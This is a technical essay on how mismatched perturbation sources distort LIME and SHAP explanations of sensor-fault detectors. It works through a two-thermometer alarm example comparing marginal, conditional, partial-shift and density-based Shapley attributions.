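# How mismatched perturbations distort LIME and SHAP explanations of degraded sensor data

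## How LIME and SHAP use altered inputs, and how sensors degrade

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining single outputs of machine-learning models. Engineers train such models on sensor readings to predict a building's energy use, recognise a machine that is about to fail or estimate the concentration of a gas. The models are usually too complicated to trace how a set of readings led to an output. LIME and SHAP therefore assign each input an attribution, a number that gives the input's share in the output.

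LIME and SHAP run the model on altered versions of the input and record how the output changes, so neither needs access to the inside of the model. The origin of the altered inputs, such as a random-number generator or an archive of old readings, is the perturbation source.

Sensors age, stick, drift and get dirty. In *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024) recommend LIME and SHAP for making fault-finding software easier to understand. In that use, the phenomenon under study (the real process the explanation should account for) is the sensor's degradation, but the perturbation source is usually healthy data, meaning readings from a time when all sensors worked as intended. How much this mismatch distorts the explanations depends on how the two methods work and on the kind of fault.

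### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input, so that a linear model can imitate it there. Take a model $f$ that receives a pump's pressure, flow and temperature, together written $x$, and returns the probability of a breakdown. LIME explains $f(x)$ in five steps:

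1. Generate a large number of altered inputs $z$.
2. Run the model on each of them and record $f(z)$.
3. Give each altered input a weight $\pi(z)$, which is larger the closer $z$ lies to $x$.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ that makes the weighted squared error $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$ as small as possible, where $z'$ is a simplified version of $z$, typically a row of ones and zeros.
5. Read off the coefficients of $g$. These are the attributions.

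In the original LIME paper, an altered text lacked some of its words, and an altered image had some patches in plain grey. A temperature reading can't simply be left out, because the model needs a number in every slot, so the software has to replace it with another number.

For numerical tables, according to its documentation, the Python package lime draws each value from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data. An option called sample_around_instance centres the draws on the instance being explained, but it is off by default. The package also by default sorts every numerical input into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. In this default case, according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the software picks one of the four bins for each input with equal probability, then draws a value inside that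 bin from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. The linear model receives a 1 if the new value is in the same bin as the actual reading, and a 0 otherwise.

The software draws each feature's value separately, so the altered inputs do not preserve correlations in the training data. If flow always rises with pressure in a working pump, LIME will still query the model with high pressure and almost no flow. The bins run from the smallest to the largest value in the training data, so once a sensor has drifted past that maximum, no newly drawn value comes near its actual reading. Garreau and von Luxburg state that their theorem does not cover such inputs.

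LIME's neighbourhood is also wider than the word "local" suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg give the weight of an altered input as $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features that have changed bins and $\nu$ sets the width. The package's documentation gives a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. At this width, an altered input that shares no bins with the actual reading still has a weight of about 0.41, compared with 1 for one that shares every bin.

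When the width is very large, the coefficient of input $j$ takes a simple form:

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_j \text{ in the same bin as } x_j]-\mathbb{E}[f(z)]\Big),$$

where $p$ is the number of bins. The attribution compares two averages, and both run over the altered inputs. With a different perturbation source the averages change, even though the model and the reading are the same as before.

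The package reports how well the linear model fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users such an estimate. The fit estimate offers little protection here because the software computes it on the same altered inputs. A good score means that $g$ imitates $f$ on those inputs, even if a degraded sensor would never produce anything like them.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It takes over a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The inputs play the part of the members and the model's output that of the earnings. With $N$ the set of all $n$ inputs, the attribution of input $i$ is

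$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here the value function $v$ gives the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are treated as known. The bracket is the change in output when input $i$ also becomes known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all inputs. The attribution is therefore the average change in output from adding $i$, taken over all orderings. The attributions of all inputs add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the output with no inputs known.

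*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that classifies current methods by their mathematical assumptions, illustrates the formula with $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and both readings equal to 1. If 0 stands in for any unknown reading, the output is 0 unless both inputs are known, and each input receives 1/2. If the stand-in values are instead 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, learning the first input changes nothing and learning the second raises the output from 0 to 1, so the attributions are 0 and 1. Both pairs are correct, but they measure the same output from different starting points, so an explanation is incomplete unless it includes the starting point.

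In practice the stand-in values usually come from background data, a collection of stored examples. Marginal replacement fills in the unknown inputs from these examples without regard to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X'}\big[f(x_S,\,X'_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $x_S$ stands for the known readings, $X'$ is a random background example and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown inputs. The software keeps the known readings, overwrites the rest with those of a stored example, runs the model, repeats this for many examples and takes the average. Conditional replacement uses only values that usually accompany the known ones:

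$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

If the pump's pressure is known to be high, marginal replacement combines it with the flow from any stored moment, while conditional replacement combines it only with flows that occur at high pressure. The two methods agree in general only if the inputs are independent, and readings from sensors on one machine rarely are.

The name SHAP has covered both conditional and marginal replacement from the start. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional expectation, then suggested assuming that inputs are independent to make the computation feasible. Under that assumption, conditional replacement becomes marginal replacement. Their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, computes the attributions with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, using weights chosen so that the solution equals the Shapley formula. This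 avoids evaluating every subset of inputs, which would number more than a million for twenty sensors. Sarpong and Commey report that Kernel SHAP uses marginal replacement by default, which they call "interventional".

TreeSHAP, a fast exact version for models built from decision trees, has a marginal option and a second option meant to estimate the conditional expectation from the splits in the trees. The second option does not estimate that expectation accurately. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) compared TreeSHAP with marginal and conditional replacement on survey data about drug use and found that its results roughly matched those of marginal replacement.

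Researchers dispute which replacement is right, but conditional replacement has a practical problem that is especially relevant to faulty sensors. It requires an estimate of which values occur together, and that estimate normally comes from healthy data. When a fault produces a known reading unlike any in the healthy data, the estimate has to extrapolate because the data don't show which values occur with that reading.

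### Off-manifold inputs

An input is off-manifold if its combination of values rarely or never occurs in the real data, though each value may be ordinary by itself. Frye and colleagues describe this in terms of constraints. If a few hidden quantities drive many readings, the readings cannot vary freely. For example, five thermometers in one well-mixed tank all follow a single temperature, so apart from noise, their readings can vary in only one direction, together, and four constraints tie them to one another. Real data lie on or near the surface defined by such constraints, which is called the manifold. Combining readings from different moments into one input generally breaks the constraints.

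Training fixes a model's output only where there are training data. Suppose that two thermometers, with readings $x_1$ and $x_2$, always agree, and compare the models $f=x_1$ and $h=x_1+100\,(x_1-x_2)$. On every real example $x_1=x_2$, so the two models give the same output, and no amount of further data of this kind will favour one over the other. At the spliced input $(1,0)$, however, $f$ returns 1 and $h$ returns 101, so a method that queries the models there will give them very different attributions. A simple model may well extrapolate sensibly off the manifold, but the training data do not test its outputs there.

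Frye and colleagues produced the effect in a real model. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The second network made the same predictions as the first on 98.5% of the data. Marginal replacement reduced the overall attribution of sex to zero in the second network, but conditional replacement explained both networks similarly. Frye and colleagues take this as an argument for conditional replacement. The result could also support marginal replacement, since the second network may make less direct use of sex. Under either reading, marginal replacement explained the networks differently because they behaved differently on inputs outside the real data.

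### How sensors fail

Jombo and colleagues define the usual sensor faults in words. The formulas below are the simplest mathematical versions of these definitions, where $s$ is the true value, $y$ is the reading and $t$ is time. They do not list dropout, the loss of readings, but it is common enough in practice to include here.

| Fault | Reading | Relation to the other sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $y=s+b$, with $b$ constant | Moves by a fixed amount; the correlation survives |
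| Drift | $y=s+r\,(t-t_0)$ after the onset $t_0$, if the drift is steady | Moves further and further; the correlation weakens over long periods |
| Stuck value | $y=c$, with $c$ constant | Breaks completely |
| Added noise | $y=s+e$, with $e$ random and zero on average | Weakens |
| Saturation | $y=\min(\max(s,L),U)$, with $L$ and $U$ the limits of the range | Holds between the limits and breaks beyond them |
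| Dropout | no $y$; software supplies a substitute | Depends on the substitute |

Their list also includes crosstalk (the sensor responds to something it should not measure), hysteresis (the reading depends on earlier values as well as the present one), spikes, and sudden jumps above the maximum.

A fault can break the relation between sensors by lowering their correlation or by producing a combination of readings that would not normally occur. A thermometer that reads three degrees too high still rises and falls with its neighbours, so its correlation with them is unchanged, but the combination is wrong because the thermometers used to agree. Noise does lower the correlation. If the noise is independent of everything else and varies as much as the true value does, the correlation with a neighbouring sensor drops to about 71% of what it was. A stuck sensor may have stopped at a normal value,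 in which case it passes any range check and can be detected only by comparison with other sensors.

A large enough fault in one of several related sensors moves the input off the manifold of healthy data before LIME or SHAP has altered anything. The model is therefore already extrapolating when it produces the output the engineer wants explained. However, if a shared cause such as dirt or a bad power supply shifts a whole group of sensors together, their readings may keep their usual relations and look like those from a healthy plant in a different state.

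### What the model responded to, which sensor is faulty, and why performance fell

An attribution directly shows only which inputs the model responded to, not which sensor is faulty or why the model's predictions have become unreliable. Suppose a pump's flow meter is stuck, but the model doesn't use flow. Suppose also that the maintenance crew has switched to a new lubricant, and the bearings now wear out in a way that never appeared in the training data. The model's breakdown warnings respond to pressure and temperature, so a perfectly computed attribution would identify those two inputs. It would not show that the flow meter is faulty or that the new lubricant has made the warnings unreliable.

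In this example, LIME gives the flow meter a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for any input that the model does not use. SHAP with marginal replacement gives exactly zero, because $v(S\cup\{i\})$ equals $v(S)$ for every set $S$. Conditional replacement may give a different result, because the flow reading carries information about the pressure if the two are related in the background data. Frye and colleagues accept that conditional attributions reflect the information in an input more than the model's direct use of it. None of these methods has identified the broken flow meter.

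Fault localisation means finding which sensor is faulty, while fault detection only establishes that some sensor is. The sensor with the largest attribution is not necessarily the faulty one, although the two are easy to confuse when the model is itself a fault detector. A detector that compares two sensors reacts to their disagreement, which does not show which of them is wrong. Jombo and colleagues consider telling a faulty sensor from a faulty machine the greatest challenge in the field. The pump's temperature reading may climb because the thermometer drifts or because a bearing overheats. If the model's inputs are the same in both cases, it returns the same output and, with the same perturbation source, LIME and SHAP return the same attributions. Separating the cases takes outside information, such as a second thermometer or an inspection.

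Measuring a model's performance requires comparing its outputs with the true values, which the standard forms of LIME and SHAP do not use. An input that changes the output a great deal can make it more accurate. The Shapley formula can also be applied to errors. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant called SAGE, whose value function is based on the model's average error when only some inputs are known. SAGE divides the model's performance on a dataset among the inputs. Explaining a fall in performance would also require comparing the periods before and after it.

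Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have confused such questions, for example by concluding from an attribution that one input matters more than another to the underlying phenomenon. That conclusion requires assumptions about how the data were generated, which the attribution does not include.

### Mismatch

A mismatch is a difference between the perturbation source and the phenomenon under study. It can arise when the altered inputs are unrealistic, like the pump with high pressure and no flow. Much recent work tries to fix this problem. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) extends LIME for images with generative models, which learn from examples to produce new images of the same kind. The altered images are meant to follow the distribution that the model meets in use, vary enough to explore the model's behaviour, and stay close to the original.

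Altered inputs can be highly realistic and still come from the wrong process. Ademi and colleagues' generators learn from the model's training data, or from data very much like them. Those data represent what the model receives in use only while the sensors work. After a sensor degrades, a good generator will still produce realistic readings of a healthy plant. Ademi and colleagues leave the explanation of inputs outside the learned distribution to future work, and a reading from a badly degraded sensor is such an input. Archived readings have the same problem. If the pump's thermometer has drifted upwards, last summer's readings are realistic alternatives because they all occurred. However, they show how the output would differ on another day with a working thermometer, when the engineer wanted to know how it would differ today without the drift.

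An altered input can be off-manifold relative to healthy data and still imitate a fault fairly well. For example, a stuck sensor reports an old value alongside the current values of all the others, and marginal replacement of that one sensor creates the same combination. Whether an altered input is realistic therefore depends on the process it is supposed to represent, and a test against healthy data can reject the most relevant inputs.

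For a linear model one can write down what the mismatch costs. Lundberg and Lee show that with independent inputs the attribution of an input with coefficient $w$ is $w\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x])$, its coefficient times the distance between the reading and the background average; marginal replacement gives the same result. Let the true temperature be $s$, the accumulated drift $D$ and the background average $m$. The reading is $s+D$, and its attribution splits into two parts:

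$$w\,(s+D-m)=wD+w\,(s-m).$$

The term $wD$ is the effect of the drift. The term $w\,(s-m)$ is the effect of the difference between today's true temperature and the archive average, and is unrelated to the fault. If the background data average to the true current temperature, the second term is zero and the attribution equals the effect of the drift, even if every correlation in the background data is wrong. Otherwise, the second term can hide or exaggerate the drift, and the attribution alone does not show which has happened. A nonlinear model's attribution does not separate neatly into these two terms, because the model's output can depend on the combination of values, and a correct average is then not enough to isolate the drift.

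## Two correlated sensors, one of them faulty

Two thermometers and a one-line alarm are enough to show how far the perturbation source can decide an explanation. Both thermometers measure the same outdoor air. After rescaling, their healthy readings over a year follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A reading of 3 therefore means a very hot day, three standard deviations above the yearly average. The alarm reacts to disagreement:

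$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

While both sensors work, its average output is $1+1-2\times 0.9=0.2$.

On one hot day the true value is 3. Sensor 1 correctly reads 3, but sensor 2 is stuck at 0, so the input is $(3,0)$ and the alarm reads 9. The difference between two healthy readings has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a difference of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations and practically never occurs without a fault. The alarm is therefore correct, but an engineer with one spare thermometer still needs to know which sensor to replace.

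With two inputs there are only two orderings, and the Shapley formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big],$$

with the roles of 1 and 2 exchanged for $\phi_2$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $\phi_1-\phi_2=v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$. Which sensor receives the larger attribution therefore depends only on the two terms in which a single reading is known. The term with both readings known is always 9. The other three depend on how the software fills in an unknown reading:

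| Replacement | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Sensor 1 (healthy) | Sensor 2 (stuck) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, from the whole year | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8.9 | −0.1 |
| Marginal, from equally hot days | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 9 | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Conditional | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 9 | 4.445 | 4.355 |
| Values that minimise the alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
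| Partial-shift, from (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Partial-shift, from (0, 0) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

### Marginal replacement

To calculate $v(\{1\})$, the software keeps the 3 from sensor 1 and takes sensor 2's reading from a random moment of the year. The average output is $\mathbb{E}[(3-X_2')^2]=3^2+1=10$, where the 1 is the variance of the borrowed reading. For $v(\{2\})$ it keeps the 0 and borrows a reading for sensor 1, which gives $\mathbb{E}[(X_1'-0)^2]=1$. With neither reading known, both come from the same stored moment and the average is the healthy 0.2. So

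$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(10-0.2)+\tfrac12(9-1)=8.9,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0.2)+\tfrac12(9-10)=-0.1.$$

The working thermometer receives all of the attribution for the alarm, and the broken one receives a slightly negative value. An engineer who assumed that the sensor with the larger attribution was faulty would discard the wrong one. Common software is likely to produce the same result, because recent releases of widely used SHAP implementations default to marginal replacement, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

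The error comes from comparing the readings with an average day. Because $v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})=x_1^2-x_2^2$, the larger attribution always goes to the reading further from the yearly average. On a hot day, with sensor 2 stuck at an ordinary value, that reading comes from the healthy sensor. Marginal replacement also queries the alarm at points such as $(3,-1)$, which two healthy thermometers would not produce, but this does not cause the error. The alarm is a known formula, not a model fitted to training data, so its output there is as meaningful as anywhere else.

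Marginal replacement sometimes ranks the sensors correctly. If the day had been average and sensor 2 had jumped to 3, the same calculation would have given attributions of −0.1 and 8.9. If sensor 2 drifts upwards to 5 on the hot day, the attributions are −6.1 and 9.9. The ranking is correct in both cases because the fault pushes the reading away from the average, but it is misleading when a fault pulls the reading back towards the average.

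Changing only the background data reverses the result. Suppose the correlation of 0.9 arises because each thermometer adds its own independent error, with variance 0.1, to a true temperature with variance 0.9. Now let the background data contain only days on which the true value was 3, so that a borrowed reading is 3 plus a small error. Keeping sensor 1's reading gives $v(\{1\})=0.1$, and keeping sensor 2's gives $v(\{2\})=3^2+0.1=9.1$. The attributions become −0.1 for sensor 1 and 8.9 for sensor 2, which is the earlier pair with the sensors exchanged. The software still combines readings from different moments without checking that they are consistent, but this does no harm because those moments all resemble today apart from the fault. To select such days, however, the engineer has to know that today is hot. Sensor 2 contradicts sensor 1 on this, so the engineer needs either a weather report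 or a prior decision to trust sensor 1.

The original pair, 8.9 and −0.1, is still correct if the aim is to describe one particular model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that marginal replacement is the right choice for that purpose. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether a borrower would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set them to their averages one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. The marginal ranking is therefore useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change about an application.

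Applied to the alarm, the same procedure first sets sensor 1's reading to the average, 0. This produces the input $(0,0)$ and silences the alarm completely. Setting sensor 2 to its average changes nothing, because its reading is already 0. The marginal attribution thus passes Chen and colleagues' test, since it identifies the reading to overwrite to stop the alarm, even though that reading is the only correct temperature in the system.

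### Conditional replacement

Conditional replacement uses the correlation. If sensor 1 reads 3, healthy data suggest that sensor 2 reads about $0.9\times3=2.7$, with a remaining variance of $1-0.9^2=0.19$. This is the two-sensor case of a formula that Chen and colleagues use for normally distributed inputs. The terms are

$$v(\{1\})=(3-2.7)^2+0.19=0.28,\qquad v(\{2\})=(0-0)^2+0.19=0.19,$$

and the attributions follow:

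$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.28-0.2)+\tfrac12(9-0.19)=4.445,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.19-0.2)+\tfrac12(9-0.28)=4.355.$$

Someone who knows only one reading, whether 3 from sensor 1 or 0 from sensor 2, expects the other sensor to agree. The alarm becomes predictable only when both readings are known, so whichever comes second in the ordering receives nearly all of the attribution, and averaging over the two orderings splits it almost in half. This fairly describes a disagreement, but it doesn't help the engineer decide which sensor is faulty, and the small difference between the attributions points to the wrong one. That difference is $(1-0.9)^2(x_1^2-x_2^2)=0.09$, so conditional replacement also favours the reading further from the average, but much more weakly.

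*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* describes the conditional version as appropriate for finding which features carry information about the prediction under the process that generated the data. For some purposes, the user wants credit split evenly between correlated features. Chen and colleagues took gene-activity data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had passed over. A biologist choosing genes for further testing can tolerate a few irrelevant ones on the list. An even split is less useful to the engineer, who has only two candidates and already knows that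 one of them is not to blame.

The phrase "the process that generated the data" is also ambiguous here, because healthy operation generated the archive but a stuck sensor generated the input $(3,0)$. The conditional terms describe what each reading would imply if both sensors worked, an assumption that the alarm has just made untenable. The value 0.19 for $v(\{2\})$ rests on treating a reading of 0 from sensor 2 as evidence that the true temperature is near 0, but a stuck sensor's reading provides no evidence about the temperature.

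Martin and Haufe (2026) explain in *cc-Shapley* why an input unrelated to a fault can receive credit for it. Their example is a blood-sugar test for diabetes, taken by a patient who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative attribution for diabetes, as though it protected the patient. They do so because the breakfast accounts for a high measurement, which makes the measurement weaker evidence of disease. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in general, but they become related once the blood sugar is known. Statisticians call this collider bias because two causal arrows meet in the blood-sugar measurement.

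The thermometers have the same structure if we want to explain the probability that sensor 2 is faulty. The true temperature influences both readings, and the fault influences only sensor 2's. Sensor 1's reading alone is no evidence about the fault, but it becomes highly informative once sensor 2's reading is known, because it shows what sensor 2 should have measured. Sensor 1 therefore receives credit for a fault that it helps detect but did not cause.

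Martin and Haufe propose replacing "given that the other input has this value" with "if someone set the other input to this value", which cuts the other input off from its usual causes. They assume no hidden common causes. The true temperature violates this assumption, but the terms for the thermometers still follow directly from the causal structure. If someone sets sensor 2's reading to 0, that reading no longer depends on any fault, so the reading from sensor 1, the healthy one, adds no information about a fault and its attribution is exactly zero. Sensor 2 is credited only with what its own reading reveals, and 0 is the most ordinary reading. Neither attribution includes the evidence from the sensors' disagreement, which set off the alarm. The correction also requires a causal diagram, and Martin and Haufe point out that observations alone generally cannot supply one.

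*A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* proposes a different repair, a value function designed for anomaly scores, which measure how irregular an input is. It replaces the unknown inputs with nearby values that make the score as low as possible. If the search is unrestricted, it always finds a partner value that matches the known reading, which is 3 for sensor 1 and 0 for sensor 2. Every term except the last is then zero, and each sensor receives 4.5. This removes the bias against sensor 1 because the yearly average no longer has any influence, but the equal attributions do not identify the faulty sensor.

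### Partial-shift replacement

Partial-shift replacement compares the degraded input with the readings from before the degradation. Without the fault, both sensors would have read 3 and the alarm 0. Giving sensor 1 its value from the degraded input changes nothing, because that value is also 3, so $v(\{1\})=f(3,3)=0$. Giving sensor 2 its degraded value sets off the alarm by itself: $v(\{2\})=f(3,0)=9$. The attributions are

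$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(9-9)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(9-0)+\tfrac12(9-0)=9.$$

Sarpong and Commey classify this kind of value function as single-reference, meaning that one fixed input replaces the background data. With $(3,3)$ as that input, the attributions of 0 to sensor 1 and 9 to sensor 2 describe the fault correctly, because they divide the change in the alarm that the fault caused, and all of that change came through sensor 2.

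The result does not depend on knowing the missing reading precisely. Two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9 rarely agree exactly, and sensor 2 might have read 2.7 without the fault. Sensor 2's attribution would then be 8.91, and sensor 1's would still be exactly 0 because its reading is the same in both inputs.

The correct attribution depends entirely on knowing what a working sensor 2 would have reported at today's temperature. The last healthy entry in the log may be different. If sensor 2 froze on an average day, when both thermometers read 0, that entry is $(0,0)$. Using it as the reference gives 9 to sensor 1 and 0 to sensor 2, which is the reverse of the truth even though the log is accurate, both readings are realistic and the arithmetic is correct. This explanation attributes the alarm to the arrival of hot weather, which did trigger it, since the stuck sensor had gone unnoticed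 while the temperature stayed near 0.

Even a log that shows the readings jumping from $(3,3)$ to $(3,0)$ doesn't establish which sensor failed. Sensor 2 may have failed, or the air may have cooled to 0 while sensor 1 stuck at 3, in which case $(0,0)$ is the right reference after all. The two sensors alone cannot settle this, but a third thermometer, a weather report, or knowledge of how fast the air can cool could. Some methods estimate the pre-fault readings from data, but with two sensors the user must decide which one to trust. Predicting sensor 2 from sensor 1 gives the reference $(3,\,2.7)$ and points to sensor 2 as the faulty one, while predicting sensor 1 from sensor 2 gives $(0,0)$ and points to sensor 1.

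The user implicitly specifies the fault's location by choosing the reference, so partial-shift replacement does not locate the fault itself. It measures how much a fault at that location contributed to the output, which becomes useful when several sensors have changed and the model weights them in a complicated way.

### LIME centred on the input

LIME's coefficients can also be slopes. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified LIME that draws its altered inputs from a normal distribution centred on the input being explained. It uses no bins and weights all altered inputs equally. They proved that, with enough samples, the coefficients equal the model's gradient (its slope in the direction of each input feature) averaged over the altered inputs.

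The alarm's slopes are $2(x_1-x_2)$ for sensor 1 and $-2(x_1-x_2)$ for sensor 2. Both are linear in the readings, so their averages over a symmetrical cloud of samples equal their values at the centre, which are 6 and −6. The same result follows from the regression. Write the altered input as $(3+e_1,\,e_2)$, with independent random changes $e_1$ and $e_2$. The output is

$$(3+e_1-e_2)^2=9+6(e_1-e_2)+(e_1-e_2)^2.$$

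Positive and negative changes are equally likely, so the last term is uncorrelated with $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the regression recovers the 6 and the −6 from the middle term.

These numbers are accurate for small changes. Raising sensor 1's reading by 0.1 raises the alarm by about 0.6 (from 9 to 9.61), and raising sensor 2's by 0.1 lowers it by about the same amount. The engineer learns that moving the readings closer together would lower the alarm. But because the alarm depends only on the difference between the readings, the two slopes are equal in size for every input and every fault, so they can never show which sensor is faulty.

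More realistic samples would not help. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem also covers normal distributions with correlated inputs, as long as the correlation is not perfect, so a version of LIME that reproduced the healthy correlation of 0.9 around the input $(3,0)$ would still return 6 and −6.

The Python package lime behaves differently unless the user turns on sampling around the instance and turns off binning. With the default four bins, sensor 1's reading of 3 falls into the top quarter of the year's readings, and sensor 2's reading of 0 lies at the edge between the two middle quarters. If the draws within each bin follow the healthy distribution, the formula for a very large neighbourhood gives coefficients of about 1.14 and −1.14, which are again equal in size. The coefficients would be the same for any reading of sensor 1 above 0.67, so a warm day and an extreme one would get the same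 explanation.

Turning off the bins creates another problem for stuck sensors. When a user asks for more than six features, the automatic setting ranks features by the absolute coefficient multiplied by the feature's value in the explained input. That value is 1 for every feature when bins are on, so the ranking depends only on the coefficients. Without bins, the product is zero for a sensor stuck at 0, such as sensor 2, however large its coefficient. In a system with many sensors, the software would drop the faulty one from the list first.

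### Shapley values from the density of healthy data

So far the alarm has been a fixed formula, and the software has had to give it complete inputs. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) avoids this step. Its value function is the negative logarithm of the probability density that healthy data assign to the known readings, $v(S)=-\ln p(x_S)$. The rarer the readings, the larger the value. Each subset of sensors has its own density, so the method doesn't need to fill in unknown readings or alter inputs. The paper's test declares a sensor faulty when its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. The paper compares this test with a simpler one that uses only the sensor's own reading, through $v(\{1\})$.

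For independent sensors the two tests are identical. The joint density is then the product of the individual densities, and its logarithm is a sum, so $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})$ equals $v(\{1\})$. The two halves of the Shapley formula are therefore equal, and $\phi_1=v(\{1\})$. Blum and colleagues proved this and confirmed it by simulating faults with constant, normally distributed and uniformly distributed offsets. With a constant offset of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, for instance, both tests made the wrong decision in 0.87% of cases.

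A simulation of dependent sensors used 20 million pairs of readings with a correlation of 0.8. Half of the pairs had a constant offset added to sensor 2, and this was repeated for offsets from 1 to 20. Although sensor 1 was healthy throughout, the Shapley test's false-alarm rate at that sensor rose towards 1 as the offset grew, while the simpler test's rate stayed low and constant.

The reason can be read off the formula. With $v(\varnothing)=0$, the Shapley value of sensor 1 is

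$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[-\ln p(x_1)\big]+\tfrac12\big[-\ln p(x_1\mid x_2)\big].$$

The first half involves only sensor 1. The second half measures how surprising sensor 1's reading is to someone who believes sensor 2. For normally distributed readings with mean 0, standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$,

$$-\ln p(x_1\mid x_2)=\frac{(x_1-\rho x_2)^2}{2\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}+\text{constant}.$$

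If sensor 2's reading contains an offset $A$, the difference $x_1-\rho x_2$ shifts by $-\rho A$, and the term grows like $\rho^2A^2/\big(2\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\big)$. With a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2, that is about $0.22A^2$, half of which enters the Shapley value. An offset of 20 therefore adds roughly 44 to the healthy sensor's score. A large enough offset pushes the score above any fixed threshold for nearly every sample.

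The paper's text gives the readings a standard deviation of 2, and therefore a variance of 4, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives a variance of 2. The growth is twice as fast with the smaller variance, so the false-alarm rate rises at smaller offsets, but it approaches one in both cases.

The false-alarm rate overstates the failure because the test applies a threshold to each Shapley value separately. For a large offset, the healthy sensor's share of the total is $\rho^2/2$, which is 32% at a correlation of 0.8 and never more than half. Comparing the two Shapley values would therefore have correctly identified sensor 2 as faulty once its offset was large.

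The comparison also fails in the hot-day example. With a correlation of 0.9 and the input $(3,0)$, the density-based Shapley values are about 14.6 for sensor 1 and 10.1 for sensor 2. The difference is $(x_1^2-x_2^2)/2=4.5$, so the reading further from the average again gets the larger value. The simpler test, which did well in the simulation, fails here too because it depends only on how rare each reading is by itself, and a 3 is rare while a 0 is common. In the simulation, the healthy sensor's reading was three or more standard deviations from its average only about once in 370 samples, so this kind of error hardly affected the false-alarm rate.

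### Shapley values from optimal classifiers

Fang and Blum (2026) replaced the density with the best possible classifier for each subset of sensors. Their value function is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the known readings if sensor 1 has a specified kind of fault with their probability if everything is healthy. A positive value favours the fault. As before, each subset has its own value function and the method alters no inputs.

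They proved that the Shapley test is again equivalent to the single-sensor test when the sensors are independent. Sensor 2's reading then carries no information about a fault at sensor 1, so $v(\{2\})=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=v(\{1\})$. For correlated sensors with equal standard deviations $\sigma$ and a constant offset $A$ at sensor 1, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_1=\frac{A}{2(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2}\big[(2-\rho^2)\,x_1-\rho\,x_2\big]-\text{constant}.$$

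With a strong positive correlation, subtracting part of sensor 2's reading removes fluctuations that both sensors share, and the offset stands out more clearly.

Fang and Blum conclude that the Shapley test is better than the single-sensor test when the correlation is close to 1 and worse when it is close to −1. In their simulations with a standard deviation of 2 and an offset of 3, the single-sensor test was wrong in 22.7% of cases. The Shapley test was wrong in 3.1% of cases at a correlation of 0.8 and in 31.4% at −0.8.

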